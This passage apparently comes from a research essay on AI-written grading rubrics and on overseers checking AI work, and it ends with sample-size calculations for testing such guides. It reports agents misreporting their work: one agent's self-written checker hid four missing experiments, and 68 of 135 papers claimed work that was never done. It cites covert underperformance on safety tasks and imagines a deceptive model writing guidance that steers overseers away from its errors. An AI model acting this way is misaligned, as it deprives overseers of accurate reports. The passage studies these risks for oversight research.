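Two studies from October 2026 examined expert guidance more closely. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) built an AI judge to rate the sources that AI systems cite in answers about the news. The team interviewed experts about how they assessed concrete examples and turned the interviews into written standards. The judge puts each source in one of six categories, such as scholarly or commercial, and flags outlets under state control. A formula from the experts converts these labels into a score from 0 to 100.

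For comparison, two AI coding agents wrote their own rubrics from a short description of the task and some examples. Each agent could revise its rubric once after seeing how it worked.

| Agreement with experts | Expert-guided judge | Claude Code's own rubric | Codex's own rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking of sources (correlation) | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| Detection of bad sources (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
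| Ranking of whole answers (correlation) | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Average error in an answer's score | 12.8 | 28.9 | 27.6 |

The expert-guided judge also ran on Claude Code, so its advantage over Claude Code's own rubric can't be due to a stronger model. But the researchers were testing their own method, and they had adjusted their judge until it agreed with expert labels that the other two weren't given. The agents also weren't given the experts' definition of a bad source, which included all commercial and informal sources. A fairer test would give an agent the same labelled examples without the written standards. The expert-guided judge's correlation for whole answers was still only 0.37.

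The other study shows that a good rubric can still leave things out. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, most of whom had worked at US national laboratories, to propose unpublished follow-ups to 15 of their papers and say what each follow-up must achieve to succeed. Claude Opus 5 turned these criteria into rubrics, and the scientists made 112 edits to the rubrics and task descriptions. Nine AI agents each attempted all 15 projects, and none of the 135 resulting papers met every requirement.

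To check the grading, the researchers asked scientists to assess three AI-written papers on each of their projects. The scientists did not know which agent had written each paper. The researchers then looked for each of the scientists' criticisms in the rubric and checked whether an AI judge using the rubric had reached the same verdict.

| Question to the scientist | Criticisms | Rubric covered the point | Covered, and the AI judge agreed |
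|---|---|---|---|
| Did the paper achieve the goal? | 41 | 100% | 100% |
| What are its major weaknesses? | 133 | 94% | 78% |
| Is it close to your own paper in quality and impact? | 73 | 75% | 48% |

The rubrics did very well on the question they addressed, but on overall quality the AI judge reproduced only about half of the scientists' criticisms. It missed some because no rubric item covered them, and more because it assessed a covered point differently from the scientists. The scientists could presumably add the missing items after reading a few papers. Better wording may not be enough to resolve the disagreements on covered points, which resemble the gap between novices and examiners who rated the same facial features.

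Human direction also matters when models write tests for other models. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent designed a test of research skills without human help, and the test was so easy that Claude Opus 5 scored 98%. When people gave detailed instructions and chose the source material, Claude scored 66% on one new test and 84% on another. When they gave only a sentence of direction, the scores were 83% and 91%. The result without human help comes from a single run, and a hard test isn't necessarily a good one. The model that designed the tests also judged their quality.

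### When the author is the system being checked

A botanist who writes a plant identification key knows more about the plants than its users do and has no reason to mislead them. A model that writes guidance for checking its own work may lack that advantage in knowledge, and it may have a reason to mislead the people checking it. In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, the model that wrote the research questions had also written the answers, including the wrong ones.

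Even a model that is trying to help may leave out what the overseer needs. If it gave a wrong answer because it believed something false, it has no reason to suggest checking that belief. Lee and colleagues describe an agent, Claude Fable 5, that planned experiments but left four of them out of its schedule. It then wrote a program that used the same schedule to check whether the work was complete. The program reported that all 41 experiments had run, so the agent never noticed the missing four. A checklist based on the original plan would have caught the omission.

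A model other than the one being checked could write the guidance, but that helps only if the two models make different mistakes. Fingerprint examiners who checked one another's work sometimes made the same error on the same print, and models trained on similar data may also share errors.

A model may also write poor guidance without saying so. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that one of its models had done this in some safety research, which is similar work. Of the 135 papers in the study by Lee and colleagues, 68 claimed that the agent had completed work it had not done. Some of those claims may have been honest mistakes, but they would still have misled an overseer who relied on the agent's own account.

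None of these experiments tested the worst case, a model that deliberately misleads its overseers. Such a model could hide its errors by writing guidance in which every item is true and relevant but directs attention to the parts of its work that are correct. An expert reading the guidance might see nothing wrong with it, because the problem would be what it omits.

Experts can remove one of these dangers by settling the criteria before the model produces its work, so that the model can't tailor them to hide a particular mistake. The guide may still fail to help overseers catch errors, so someone has to test it on known errors.

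### How many known errors a test needs

Suppose that overseers catch 50% of a model's errors without a guide, and that the guide's supporters think it raises this to 70%. For a conventional significance test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, the number of errors needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.5 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3] ÷ (0.7 − 0.5)² ≈ 90.

If 5% of the model's outputs are wrong, each group must check about 1,800 outputs to encounter 90 errors. At 20 minutes per output, that takes 600 hours per group. The requirement grows quickly for better models and smaller improvements:

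| Share of errors caught, without and with the guide | Errors per group | Outputs per group if 5% are wrong | Outputs per group if 1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 70% | 90 | 1,800 | 9,000 |
| 50% and 60% | 385 | 7,700 | 38,500 |

These figures apply only if every judgment is independent. If each person checks many outputs, or many people check the same few errors, the test needs more data. Both groups can check the same set of outputs, which halves the number that experts must verify beforehand.

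The test also has to measure false alarms, because overseers might catch more errors only by becoming more suspicious, as with the three-point melanoma checklist. Among 1,800 outputs, the guide in the first row would help overseers catch 18 more errors (63 instead of 45). If it also made them reject an extra 5% of the 1,710 correct outputs, they would raise about 86 more false alarms.

Researchers can avoid most of this work by planting errors in correct outputs, so that each group sees 90 errors among a few hundred outputs instead of among 1,800. But planted errors may be easier to spot than the model's own, and overseers who see errors that often may stay more alert than they would in practice. A sensible compromise is to screen guides with planted errors and then test the best one on the model's own errors.

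A guide that passes such a test may stop working when a new model makes different mistakes, just as new image generators may no longer produce the flaws that people have learned to look for. Overseers who use the guide on work that no expert can verify are also assuming that the errors there look like the known ones.
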